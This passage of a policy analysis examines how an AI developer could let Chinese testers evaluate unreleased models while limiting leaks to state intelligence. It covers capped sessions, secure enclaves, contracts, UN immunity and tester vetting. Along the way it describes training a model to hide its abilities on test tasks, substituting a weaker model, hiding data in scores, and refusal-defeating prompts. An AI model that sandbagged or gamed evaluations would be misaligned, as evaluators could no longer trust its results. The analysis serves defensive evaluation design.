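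The public cases may also understate the problem. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who studies Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that Ding had behaved like other defendants, only more blatantly, because he advertised the technology he had allegedly stolen around China. Investigators are more likely to catch someone who does that than an employee who keeps quiet. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to settle it privately. Much of the evidence that would connect a thief to the state is in China, where American investigators can't collect it, and what American intelligence agencies know may be too secret to use in a trial.

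These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A developer therefore cannot use the cases to estimate how likely a given Chinese researcher is to leak, and the researcher's nationality is a poor substitute for evidence. In Hu's case, officials started with a suspicion based on nationality and then looked for a charge.

### Motive, capacity and compulsion

Motive is the easiest part to establish. If Anthropic is right, Chinese developers want the answers of American models soon after release. Ding thought that knowledge of Google's systems would attract investors and state support. The evidence of capacity is also fairly good, since GTG-1002 attacked dozens of organisations, although the OpenAI emails show that attempts can fail.

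The clearest public evidence about the MSS itself comes from the aircraft industry. In November 2021 a federal jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the MSS's bureau in Jiangsu province, of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets from American aviation companies. Xu approached one target, an engineer at GE Aviation, through a university in Nanjing, which invited the engineer to give a talk and paid his expenses. Xu met him there under a false name. This was also a China Initiative case, so the programme had some success.

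Xu's method is worrying for anyone planning a scientific exchange, because a real university provided the invitation and the audience. But the engineer gave his talk in early June 2017, weeks before the National Intelligence Law took effect, so the MSS could get a university's help without it. That fits the view of Carlsson and others that the law put existing practice in writing.

These cases offer almost no evidence about whether Chinese law compels disclosure, because the people who took information seem to have done so willingly. Ding hoped to get rich, the distillers hoped to improve their products, and state hackers were doing their jobs. Evidence of compulsion would have to come from a case in which a person or institute wanted to keep a foreign partner's secret but gave it up because an officer demanded it.

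The absence of such a case is not very reassuring either, given the duty of secrecy. A person who obeyed an officer's demand would also normally break no Chinese law and might never come within reach of an American court. Public cases are therefore weak evidence of how often, if ever, the MSS makes such demands.

None of the cases in the table involves a leak by a government AI evaluator. A leak by an evaluator from any country would be more relevant evidence than these cases, because the developer would have trusted that evaluator with its model for testing. Government evaluators have also existed for only a short time, and even a record with no leaks would mostly show how testers behave when they work for the developer's own government or one of its allies.

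The nearest parallel is probably still the case of Hangzhou DPTech, which Microsoft trusted with early warnings of software flaws, much as an AI developer would trust a tester. But when Microsoft expelled the company, it did not say that any Chinese authority had asked for the information.

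## Limiting what testers can see and take away

Microsoft reduced what its Chinese partners received without first having to prove that anyone in Beijing had asked them for it. An AI developer can take the same approach with a tester, because even if the law requires an institute and its researchers to cooperate, they cannot give officials files they never had or describe answers they never saw.

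This principle covers only past tests. An intelligence officer who learns of an upcoming test could ask the tester to bring back more, and Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law lets the intelligence services arrange such help in advance. The developer therefore has to consider both what an honest tester would keep and what a tester could take if it tried.

A developer and a Chinese tester could cooperate in six main ways, listed here roughly from least to most exposure. They could exchange methods, test released models together, have the developer run the tester's questions, hold supervised sessions, work at the developer's premises, or run white-box tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer.

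### Sharing methods and testing released models

Exchanging methods exposes the developer least, but some methods are more sensitive than others. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to tell the rest of the Network. It recommends that they share information by default unless it is sensitive or proprietary, or a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. They should withhold such information from the Network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally, and should decide unclear cases one by one.

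| Tier | What it contains | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents | A leak would do little harm, and sharing saves duplicate work |
| "Gray Area" | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, test results shared after a model's release | Leaked methods could help people draw out dangerous abilities, and detailed results could upset developers |
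| "High Trust" | Results shared before release, pre-release access, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Leaks could help rivals catch up or help thieves steal models, and developers might stop cooperating |

Thurnherr wrote for institutes already in the Network. When dealing with China, a cautious government would probably move most of the "Gray Area" into the top tier. Thurnherr notes that even leaked test results can lead a competitor to research it would not otherwise have tried.

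*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of cooperation between rivals: that joint work advances dangerous AI everywhere, that it helps the rival more, that it exposes other national secrets, and that it gives someone a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor. Thurnherr is a co-author, as is Scott Singer, who also studied CnAISDA.

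They find verification and protocols easier to share than the other areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It mostly confirms what the parties have already told each other, so it need not reveal new abilities. Protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of incidents, mainly record what everyone already knows.

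Sharing infrastructure is harder, because a rival could tamper with the computers or use them to build more capable systems. Work on evaluations is even harder to separate from work on capabilities. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. But Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out joint evaluations, and they see less risk in testing whether a model produces false or biased content.

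The two proposals differ on sharing infrastructure mostly because they use the word for different things. Thurnherr would share it by default, but she has in mind testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute built. Bucknall and colleagues agree that such software carries little risk, and are mainly concerned about things like shared computing clusters.

The United States shared a safety method with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In a comparable exchange on AI, the MSS would learn something about how Americans test models, and perhaps how to train a model that passes, but neither government would learn whether the next model was dangerous.

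The two sides could learn more by running the same tests on a model with public weights and comparing results. Each side can download its own copy, so the MSS learns nothing about the model that it could not learn anyway, though it might still learn from the partner's techniques. The main drawback is that the testing comes after release, when a tester who finds a serious danger can no longer delay the release and nobody can recall the weights.

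### Letting the developer run the tests

A tester doesn't need direct access to an unreleased model to evaluate it. The Shanghai institute could send its questions to the American developer, which would run them and return only the scores. The MSS could then learn from the institute that the model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks, but not which commands it used.

The drawback is that the developer sees the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises many proposals for secure testing because they protect the developer's model but let the developer see the tester's questions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a dishonest developer could train the model to hide its abilities on those particular tasks or to behave safely only on them.

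The questions can also reveal what the tester's government fears and how its networks are built, so the institute would probably send a less specific test, and both sides would learn less from it.

Testers who could only submit a fixed list of questions and receive a table of scores couldn't follow up on an odd answer, which they usually want to do straight away. Britain's AI Security Institute works closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and repair weaknesses in their safeguards, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. That kind of work would be very hard to do under such limits.

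### Supervised sessions and query limits

In a supervised black-box session, the tester logs in to a model on the developer's machines, and the developer records every exchange. The tester can follow up on surprising answers, but it may also keep the answers it sees. To prevent those answers from being used to train another model (distillation), the developer could cap the number of exchanges.

Suppose the Shanghai institute wants to ask the model 500 questions about biology and chemistry, ten times each, which takes 5,000 exchanges. It also wants to make 100 forbidden requests in fifty wordings each, which takes another 5,000. Finally, it wants the model to attack twenty practice networks ten times each. If the model needs 100 exchanges per attack to issue commands and read the results, this adds 20,000. The developer agrees to a cap of 30,000 exchanges, which covers all three tests.

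The table compares that cap with the volumes Anthropic has alleged. The Alibaba figure comes from ThePrint, which reports that Anthropic counted the exchanges between May and July 2026.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged | The cap as a share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 20% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Under 0.9% |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Under 0.3% |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | Under 0.02% |

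At the Alibaba campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 30,000 exchanges would take about fifteen minutes. A cap on exchanges alone doesn't limit how much text testers can collect, because one exchange can be a single word or several pages. The developer could also limit tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the institute would collect 30 million tokens. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that an American government advisory accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, probably with Beijing's awareness.

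Even a small number of exchanges can be useful for distillation. Anthropic says that some distillers wanted Claude to produce the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A tester that ignored the agreed plan could use 30,000 exchanges to generate such tasks. The planned test contains only 620 distinct tasks, so the developer could also limit the number of distinct tasks, but it would need to read the questions to enforce that limit.

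A cap cannot protect a secret that fits in one exchange. If the institute finds a short prompt that defeats the model's refusals, the MSS needs only that prompt to defeat them too. A single exchange can likewise reveal a flaw the model finds in an email server. The developer's best protection is the log, which it can use to see which prompts worked and fix those weaknesses before launch. Makers of other software, such as the email server, may need longer to fix the flaws the model finds.

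A low cap also makes rare failures easy to miss. If the model's refusals fail once in every 10,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts give a tester only a 39 per cent chance of seeing a failure. The tester would need about 30,000 attempts, the whole budget, for a 95 per cent chance.

Even close allies rarely get this much access to the most sensitive models. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, Britain's institute was the only non-American body that could access it to judge its safety, according to CEPA, a think tank. A supervised session for a Chinese institute would therefore be a large concession, whatever the cap.

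### Working without devices

The developer could have the testers work on its own premises and computers, leave their phones and laptops outside, and go home without files or notes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers only recorded data, so an officer in Shanghai could not use it to collect anything from the test.

But officers could still question the testers under the National Intelligence Law. Like the researcher in Singapore, the testers could pass on whatever they remembered, such as a score or a short prompt. If the developer let them see the model's internals, they might also remember how its engineers had designed it. Testers would be able to pass on more after several visits, or if several of them each remembered a different part.

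Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems while checking something else. Having inspectors work in a separate room with a remote connection to the model would prevent some of this.

They also describe how the Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem. It let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. An AI developer could similarly supply the computers and agree in advance how much detail they would display. The testers would get less done, though, because they could not bring their usual tools or consult colleagues at home. They would also have to trust computers that belonged to the company whose model they were testing.

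### How a secure enclave works

Until recently, either the tester in a sensitive test had to trust the developer with its questions, or the developer had to trust the tester with its weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). A secure enclave is meant to make this trust unnecessary. It encrypts the data in a computer's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

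The protection relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip. The chip uses them to sign statements that outsiders can check against the manufacturer's certificates. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the enclave's software that changes if anyone alters the code.

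Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can build a private test on this. Applied to the Shanghai institute and an American developer, it would work as follows:

1. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts the software they have agreed on. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each asks the enclave for the signed hash and compares it with the hash of the agreed software. Where the source code is public, either can rebuild the software and calculate the hash independently.
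3. If they need to, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the questions, so that each can check that its code works with the other's.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The institute uploads its questions and the code that scores the answers. Both use encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but only if a program confirms that those parts use nothing except approved operations, none of which can send data out.
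6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them and shuts down.

If everything works, the institute can test the model without ever holding the weights or showing the developer its questions. The same method could support white-box tests, in which the institute's code would examine the model's activations inside the enclave and send out only a conclusion, such as whether the model seemed to be hiding knowledge of chemistry. But the institute's researchers could not browse the model's internals, which is often how people find things they had not thought to look for.

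The enclave can therefore expose less than a supervised session, but a failure would do much more damage, because the weights are inside. Some earlier enclaves leaked information through side channels, such as the time a computation takes, and others failed when attackers deliberately caused hardware faults. An American developer would be unwise to put the computer in a building that the MSS could enter.

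Trask and colleagues say the system is safe as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not work together to break it. In their test, those companies were all American, so a Chinese institute would have to trust that Washington could not make them work together. Foreign developers have much the same worry about Beijing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) includes homomorphic encryption among its alternatives. This method computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, so nobody has to trust the chip to keep the data secret, but it is still far too slow for a large model.

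### What the pilots achieved

Britain's institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave in 2024. In place of a secret model and secret test questions, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes on a joint call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The tester could see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide.

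The first test in which both the developer and the tester had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private test of harmful content. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

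This is good evidence that the method can work between organisations that already trust each other fairly well, but much weaker evidence that it can work between rivals. Google could not rewrite all of the model's code with public components in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because Google uses private keys to produce it. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and checked the report on what software was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all this, but they all work for organisations that took part.

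Size is another limit. The pilot used a single Nvidia chip and one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a trusted result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. Connecting many enclaves also creates new side channels, since the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, so the technology may improve quickly.

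### What an enclave still lets out

Hiding a model's weights from testers does not stop them from reading its answers. AVERI's staff had to read the answers because they graded them themselves. If the Shanghai institute did the same, an officer could later ask for the answers, just as after an ordinary black-box test. To prevent this, the developer would have to insist that a program grade the answers inside the enclave and release only scores. Automated grading works for a question with one correct answer, but it is less reliable for judging whether a long reply would help someone make a weapon.

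Hiding the questions also means the developer has no log of them. A developer that cannot read the prompts cannot tell a biology test from an attempt at distillation, or learn which prompt got past its safeguards. It could write a limit on exchanges into the approved code, but it would have to rely on the tester to report the weaknesses. A developer that distrusts the tester might reasonably prefer an ordinary session that it can watch.

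Malicious scoring code could hide other information in the scores it returns. Suppose the enclave returns 500 scores with six decimal places each. Six digits can take a million values, so each score could hide about 20 bits, or about 10,000 bits in all. That is enough for about 1,250 characters of text, which could describe a software flaw. Stealing a model with a trillion weights this way, at one byte per weight, would take 400 billion scores. Reviewing the code should catch crude attempts, and returning only a single whole-number percentage would leave room for about one character.

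Even an honest score leaks some information. If the MSS learned that an unreleased model had broken into fourteen of twenty networks, it would know that China's defenders had only weeks to prepare and that the abilities were within reach of Chinese developers. To reveal less, the enclave could report only whether the model had passed an agreed danger level, such as ten networks. But if the institute could repeat the question with different levels, it could work out the exact number from five yes-or-no answers. Keeping the score within the developer would prevent the leak, but would leave little reason to involve a tester.

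### Preventing the host from faking results

The less a tester can see, the more easily the host can deceive it. A developer that runs the questions itself could change the scores. It could also use a weaker model that cannot hack, or a version with stronger refusals than the one it plans to sell. The Chinese side would then get false assurance about the model, and so could an American institute testing a Chinese model under the same terms.

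An enclave makes some of this cheating much harder. Normally, a computer's owner could claim to run one program while running another and send back invented results. The signed hash would reveal that substitution, as well as any change to the program after both sides have checked it. But a hash of the software does not prove that the developer has uploaded the right weights, so a company could still load a harmless model in place of the real one.

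The developer could reduce this doubt by giving the tester a hash of the weights before the test. The enclave would confirm that the uploaded weights matched the hash, which would reveal nothing useful about them. If the company later published the weights, anyone could check that they matched the ones it had submitted. If it sold access over the internet instead, the tester would need a way to verify which model the company's servers were running, perhaps by having the servers sign the same hash. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes chips that could prove which model a test had used. Until such chips are in common use, a Chinese institute would have to take an American developer's word that the model it tested was the one on sale.

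## Legal promises, immunity and choice of testers

Even a tester who works through a secure enclave learns at least the test results, such as that a model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks. Whether the MSS learns them too depends on who the tester is and what the tester and the Chinese government have promised. A promise is most useful if it binds the security services, someone outside China could detect a breach, and a breach would harm Beijing's interests.

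### Confidentiality agreements

A developer would probably start with a contract that forbids the Shanghai institute from showing its results to outsiders. The contract would not bind the MSS, because the ministry would not be a party to it.

The institute might not break the contract by handing over its logs. Confidentiality agreements usually make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, because otherwise a court order could force a signatory to break either the contract or the law. Even if the developer insisted on leaving the exception out, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce a promise to turn officers away, because Article 153 of China's Civil Code generally voids agreements that violate mandatory legal rules.

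The contract could send disputes to arbitrators in Singapore instead. China has joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires its courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But the courts may refuse if an award conflicts with public policy, and they might well refuse one that penalized an institute for obeying the Ministry of State Security. The developer could avoid Chinese courts by having the institute leave a deposit in a foreign bank, but the developer would still need to prove a leak before claiming the money.

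Contracts often require the signatory to warn the other side about an official demand, but the secrecy duty in Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law would probably forbid such a warning. The developer could ask the institute to confirm every month that it had received no demand, and treat a missing confirmation as a warning. Some American companies have published statements of this kind, called warrant canaries. But a Chinese institute that let one lapse would be revealing intelligence work, and its director could be detained for it.

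A contract is more useful against private theft. If a researcher took the results to a start-up, as Ding took Google's files, the developer could sue, and the Chinese state would have less reason to protect the researcher. The contract could also require the institute to delete its logs soon after the test, before officers ask for them.

### The 2015 promise on trade secrets

China's leaders can order the MSS to leave a tester alone, so a written commitment from Beijing could achieve more than a contract. The United States obtained a comparable commitment on 25 September 2015, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's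 requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to set up a high-level dialogue, according to Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*.

Beijing made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. By the summer of 2015, news reports suggested that Washington was ready to impose sanctions on those who profited from such thefts. Segal and Laskai say in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent a senior Party official to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington.

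The American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or serving Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into networks in the United States. The monthly number fell from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

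But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot have started it, though it may have helped keep the numbers down. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officials who misused state resources, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

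Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, suggests that public American accusations helped Xi by exposing hackers who used state resources without permission. If Goldsmith is right, a promise from Beijing is most reliable when Xi already wants to stop the conduct. Xi had reasons to discipline officers who were hacking for private gain, but it is less clear why he would want to stop the MSS from reading a useful report about an American model.

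Break-ins may also have fallen less than FireEye's count suggests, because it could count only the ones it detected. Segal and Laskai think Beijing may have planned all along to move the work from the military's rather conspicuous hackers to more skilled ones at the MSS. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Whether those break-ins violated the promise depends on their purpose, and FireEye often could not tell whether a group wanted information, such as data on navigation technology, for commercial or military use.

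American officials later accused China of violating the agreement. In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals who worked for the security company Boyusec, charging them with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Reuters reported that he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, and Bloomberg reported that he said the deterioration had begun the previous year.

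By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese officials may have seen little left to gain from keeping the promise. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, adds that Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. The Asia Society notes that an official US-China dialogue on AI, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, also did not continue after the next change of government in Washington.

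The episode gives a developer some reason for hope, because hacking stayed low for perhaps two years after the promise. But the promise was backed by a threat of sanctions, and nobody can say how much of the restraint came from the promise itself.

### Writing a promise about testing

The wording of the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi would not cover an officer who asked the Shanghai institute for its logs, because the officer would not be hacking anyone and the MSS could say it wanted the logs for national security. Burke observes that the two leaders tacitly exempted hacking for national security and never said where it ended and commercial hacking began. He thinks this may be one reason the agreement eroded, since Chinese leaders could treat the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as a security matter. An AI model that can write software and attack a power grid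 has both kinds of use.

A promise about testing would therefore have to apply regardless of purpose. It could say that no Chinese body except the named tester, and specifically not the MSS, the police or the military, would seek, receive or use the information. In the 2015 text, the two sides agreed to help each other's investigations "in a manner consistent with their respective national laws", as Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* quotes it. A testing agreement should leave out that phrase, because it would let Beijing use Article 7 without breaking its promise.

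Beijing would presumably ask for the same promise about Chinese models. Washington might struggle to give it, because its own national security agencies lead classified tests of new models. If neither government could accept such a strict promise, they might agree on a list of what each tester may report to its own government, such as whether a model exceeded an agreed danger level.

A breach would also be harder to detect than in 2015. Hackers leave traces on their victims' networks, which allowed FireEye to count break-ins without Beijing's help, but a foreigner would see no trace of an official copying a file in Shanghai. The developer could try to detect copying, for instance by including the address of a decoy server in the test materials and watching for anyone who connects to it. Segal and Laskai recommend a similar trick against hackers, filling networks with fake data. But a careful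 intelligence service would read the file without connecting to the server, and an honest institute that discovered the trap might reasonably end the cooperation.

If Washington found a breach, it could end the tests and impose sanctions. Losing future tests would hurt the scientists more than the MSS, so the threat of sanctions would probably matter more, as it seems to have done in 2015.

### International staff and their immunities

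Testing under the United Nations would give testers protections that a contract cannot. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. Under the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which China joined in 1979, the UN's archives and documents are inviolable wherever they are. The convention also bars governments from searching UN premises and gives UN staff immunity from legal process for their official acts. Outside experts on UN missions are immune from arrest, and their papers are inviolable too.

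If the Shanghai logs belonged to a UN testing body, an officer who seized them under Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law would put China in breach of a treaty. So would an officer who arrested a UN expert to get her notes. These rules therefore apply to the security services, at least on paper.

The Convention's protections also apply to a government's treatment of its own citizens. In the 1980s Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a human rights report for the UN, from travelling to present it. The International Court of Justice advised in December 1989 that the Convention protected him even in his own country. The opinion had little time to take effect, because the Romanian government fell within days. China has not accepted the clause of the Convention that makes the court's opinions decisive in disputes between the UN and a member state, so a similar opinion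 would not bind it.

Meng Hongwei's case shows how little an international post may protect a Chinese citizen. Meng was president of Interpol, the international police organisation, and a Chinese vice-minister of public security. He disappeared in September 2018 after flying from France to China. After Interpol asked for an explanation, the Chinese authorities announced on 7 October that he was under investigation, and Interpol received his resignation the same day. A Chinese court sentenced him in 2020 to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes. His wife says the case was political.

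Meng's case differs from the one a developer would worry about. Interpol is not part of the UN, so the 1946 Convention did not cover him. The charges concerned his work as a Chinese official, so immunity for official acts at an international body would not have blocked them. There is also no public evidence that Beijing detained him to learn Interpol's secrets. But officers who hold someone on one charge can question them about anything else. A Chinese scientist working for a UN testing body would be no safer than Meng on a visit home, and her disappearance would attract much less attention.

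Countries other than China might also misuse an international body. In the 1990s UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. American officials later told newspapers that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Chinese negotiators could cite this if the United States proposed an international body with many American staff.

### The Chinese case for UN testing

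The UN has no body that tests advanced AI models before release, but Chinese institutions have made proposals that point towards one. The *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, summarises the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, and for a UN-centred approach to governing AI.

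That November, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* set out a more detailed proposal. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and staff of CAICT and BAAI contributed. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposes shared evaluation tools and testing platforms that would warn countries of dangerous models. Governments could then activate emergency procedures, which might include suspending experiments or withdrawing a model.

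The report's main reason is that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border testing of advanced models. China is outside that group, so it has an obvious interest in the argument, but a dangerous model could still harm countries that had no part in testing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

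Chinese researchers also argue that nobody can properly assess a system without access to it. The Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. The researchers are right that proper assessment requires access, but that access would also be valuable to an intelligence service.

It is uncertain how much the Chinese leadership cares about the proposal. China's internet regulator organises the conference, so the report may influence the regulator, but AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. In March 2026 the committee behind the report held a symposium in Beijing to plan another report, on understanding and jointly governing the risks of advanced AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

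UN testing would give a developer better legal protection but probably more people to worry about. Officials from dozens of countries might expect to see the results, and several of those countries have capable intelligence services. The UN body could reduce the risk by restricting the details to a small technical staff and giving member states only a conclusion.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would be a weaker choice. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the founding agreement describes the organization as independent and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that it is outside the UN system, so its staff and files would need their own immunities. It is also headquartered in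 Shanghai, where Chinese officers could reach any logs it kept.

Either route would need American consent, which looks unlikely for now. Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### A neutral host

Two governments that could not agree on an international body might accept a laboratory in a third country, such as Switzerland or Singapore. The host would keep the computers and records out of Chinese officers' reach. It could also criminalize passing test results to a foreign government and prosecute anyone who did so while still in the country.

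The host country could do little once a tester returned to China. Its courts might convict her in her absence, but China does not extradite its own citizens.

Both sides would also have to trust the host. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. Journalists revealed this in 2020. Some customers trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral. A Chinese institute that brought secret test questions to Geneva would remember this and would probably want its own experts to inspect the computers first.

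### Universities, ministries and reporting duties

A developer could instead choose testers with fewer ties to the state. The simplest way would be to admit universities and exclude ministry institutes such as CAICT. University laboratories have the same duty to help the MSS on request, but they do not routinely report to a ministry.

Under the rule, the developer would have to ask what a testing body does with its findings, including whether it regularly briefs ministries, the military or the security services. The rule could not depend on ownership, as the FCC's rule for testing laboratories largely does, because Tsinghua is a public university and would fail such a test.

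Excluding CAICT would mean losing some expertise. In November 2025, CAICT published tests of fifteen Chinese coding models in which people without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in about a third of their attempts, according to AI Safety in China. But universities can do such work too. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built PACEbench, which tests whether models can break into groups of defended machines.

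The greater loss from choosing a university with no links to the government would be political. Such a university would be a safer tester, but it would be less useful for persuading Beijing that a model is dangerous, or that a developer's safeguards work, because officials have to hear the result from someone they trust.

A narrower rule would exclude anyone with a duty to report findings to the state. An AI developer could ask each institution and researcher about such duties, as Microsoft does in its early-warning programme. It could also ask about government grants, advisory posts and company interests. Such screening might exclude Xue Lan, because he advises China's cabinet, but scientists like him are also the most able to get a warning to the leadership.

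The rule would have to be limited to duties to volunteer information, because a rule covering every duty to hand over information on request would exclude all Chinese organisations and citizens.

### Vetting individuals

Vetting can find existing ties. A check on Ding's business interests might have found his Chinese start-up. Vetting cannot predict whether an officer will approach a tester a year later, so the developer would need to repeat the checks and should not expect too much from them.

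Beijing might object to American officials investigating its scientists, but letting one side reject the other's experts has a precedent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States have both joined, a government can reject individual inspectors before they are assigned to inspect its sites. If an AI agreement gave both sides the same right, the developer's government could refuse a Chinese tester without publicly accusing anyone of spying.

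Excluding all Chinese citizens would be easier to administer. The best argument for it is that Article 7 binds citizens wherever they live, so supporting the rule doesn't require assuming that anyone is disloyal. People with relatives in China may also be easier to pressure.

But a tester's citizenship is a poor guide to how much the MSS could obtain. Suppose a French engineer works for the Shanghai institute and stores the test logs there. Officers could take the logs and question him, although Article 7 imposes no duty on him as a citizen. They could get far less from a Chinese citizen who has taught in Toronto for twenty years and leaves the test without notes, yet a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude the professor and admit the engineer.

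Banning Chinese citizens from outside testing would also be inconsistent, because Chinese citizens work for American AI companies and some of them see much more of a model than an outside tester would. Extending the ban to these employees would deprive the companies of skilled researchers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Anming Hu's prosecution showed how much suspicion based on nationality can harm someone whom a court later acquits.

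Broad bans can also affect friendly countries. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar "foreign nationals" from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that foreign adversaries and others might get past its safeguards. The Asia Society thinks the order may have encouraged companies and governments around the world to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off in the same way.

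American law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. A developer that set its own nationality rule might therefore have a weaker legal defense than one that followed a government order.

It would be fairer to judge testers by their employer, their reporting duties, where they live and what they would take home from the tests, and to apply the same criteria to Americans who test Chinese models. Many Chinese researchers would still fail, but some could pass by, for example, giving up an advisory post. A Chinese citizen cannot give up the duty in Article 7 so easily, so the developer would have to limit what she sees.
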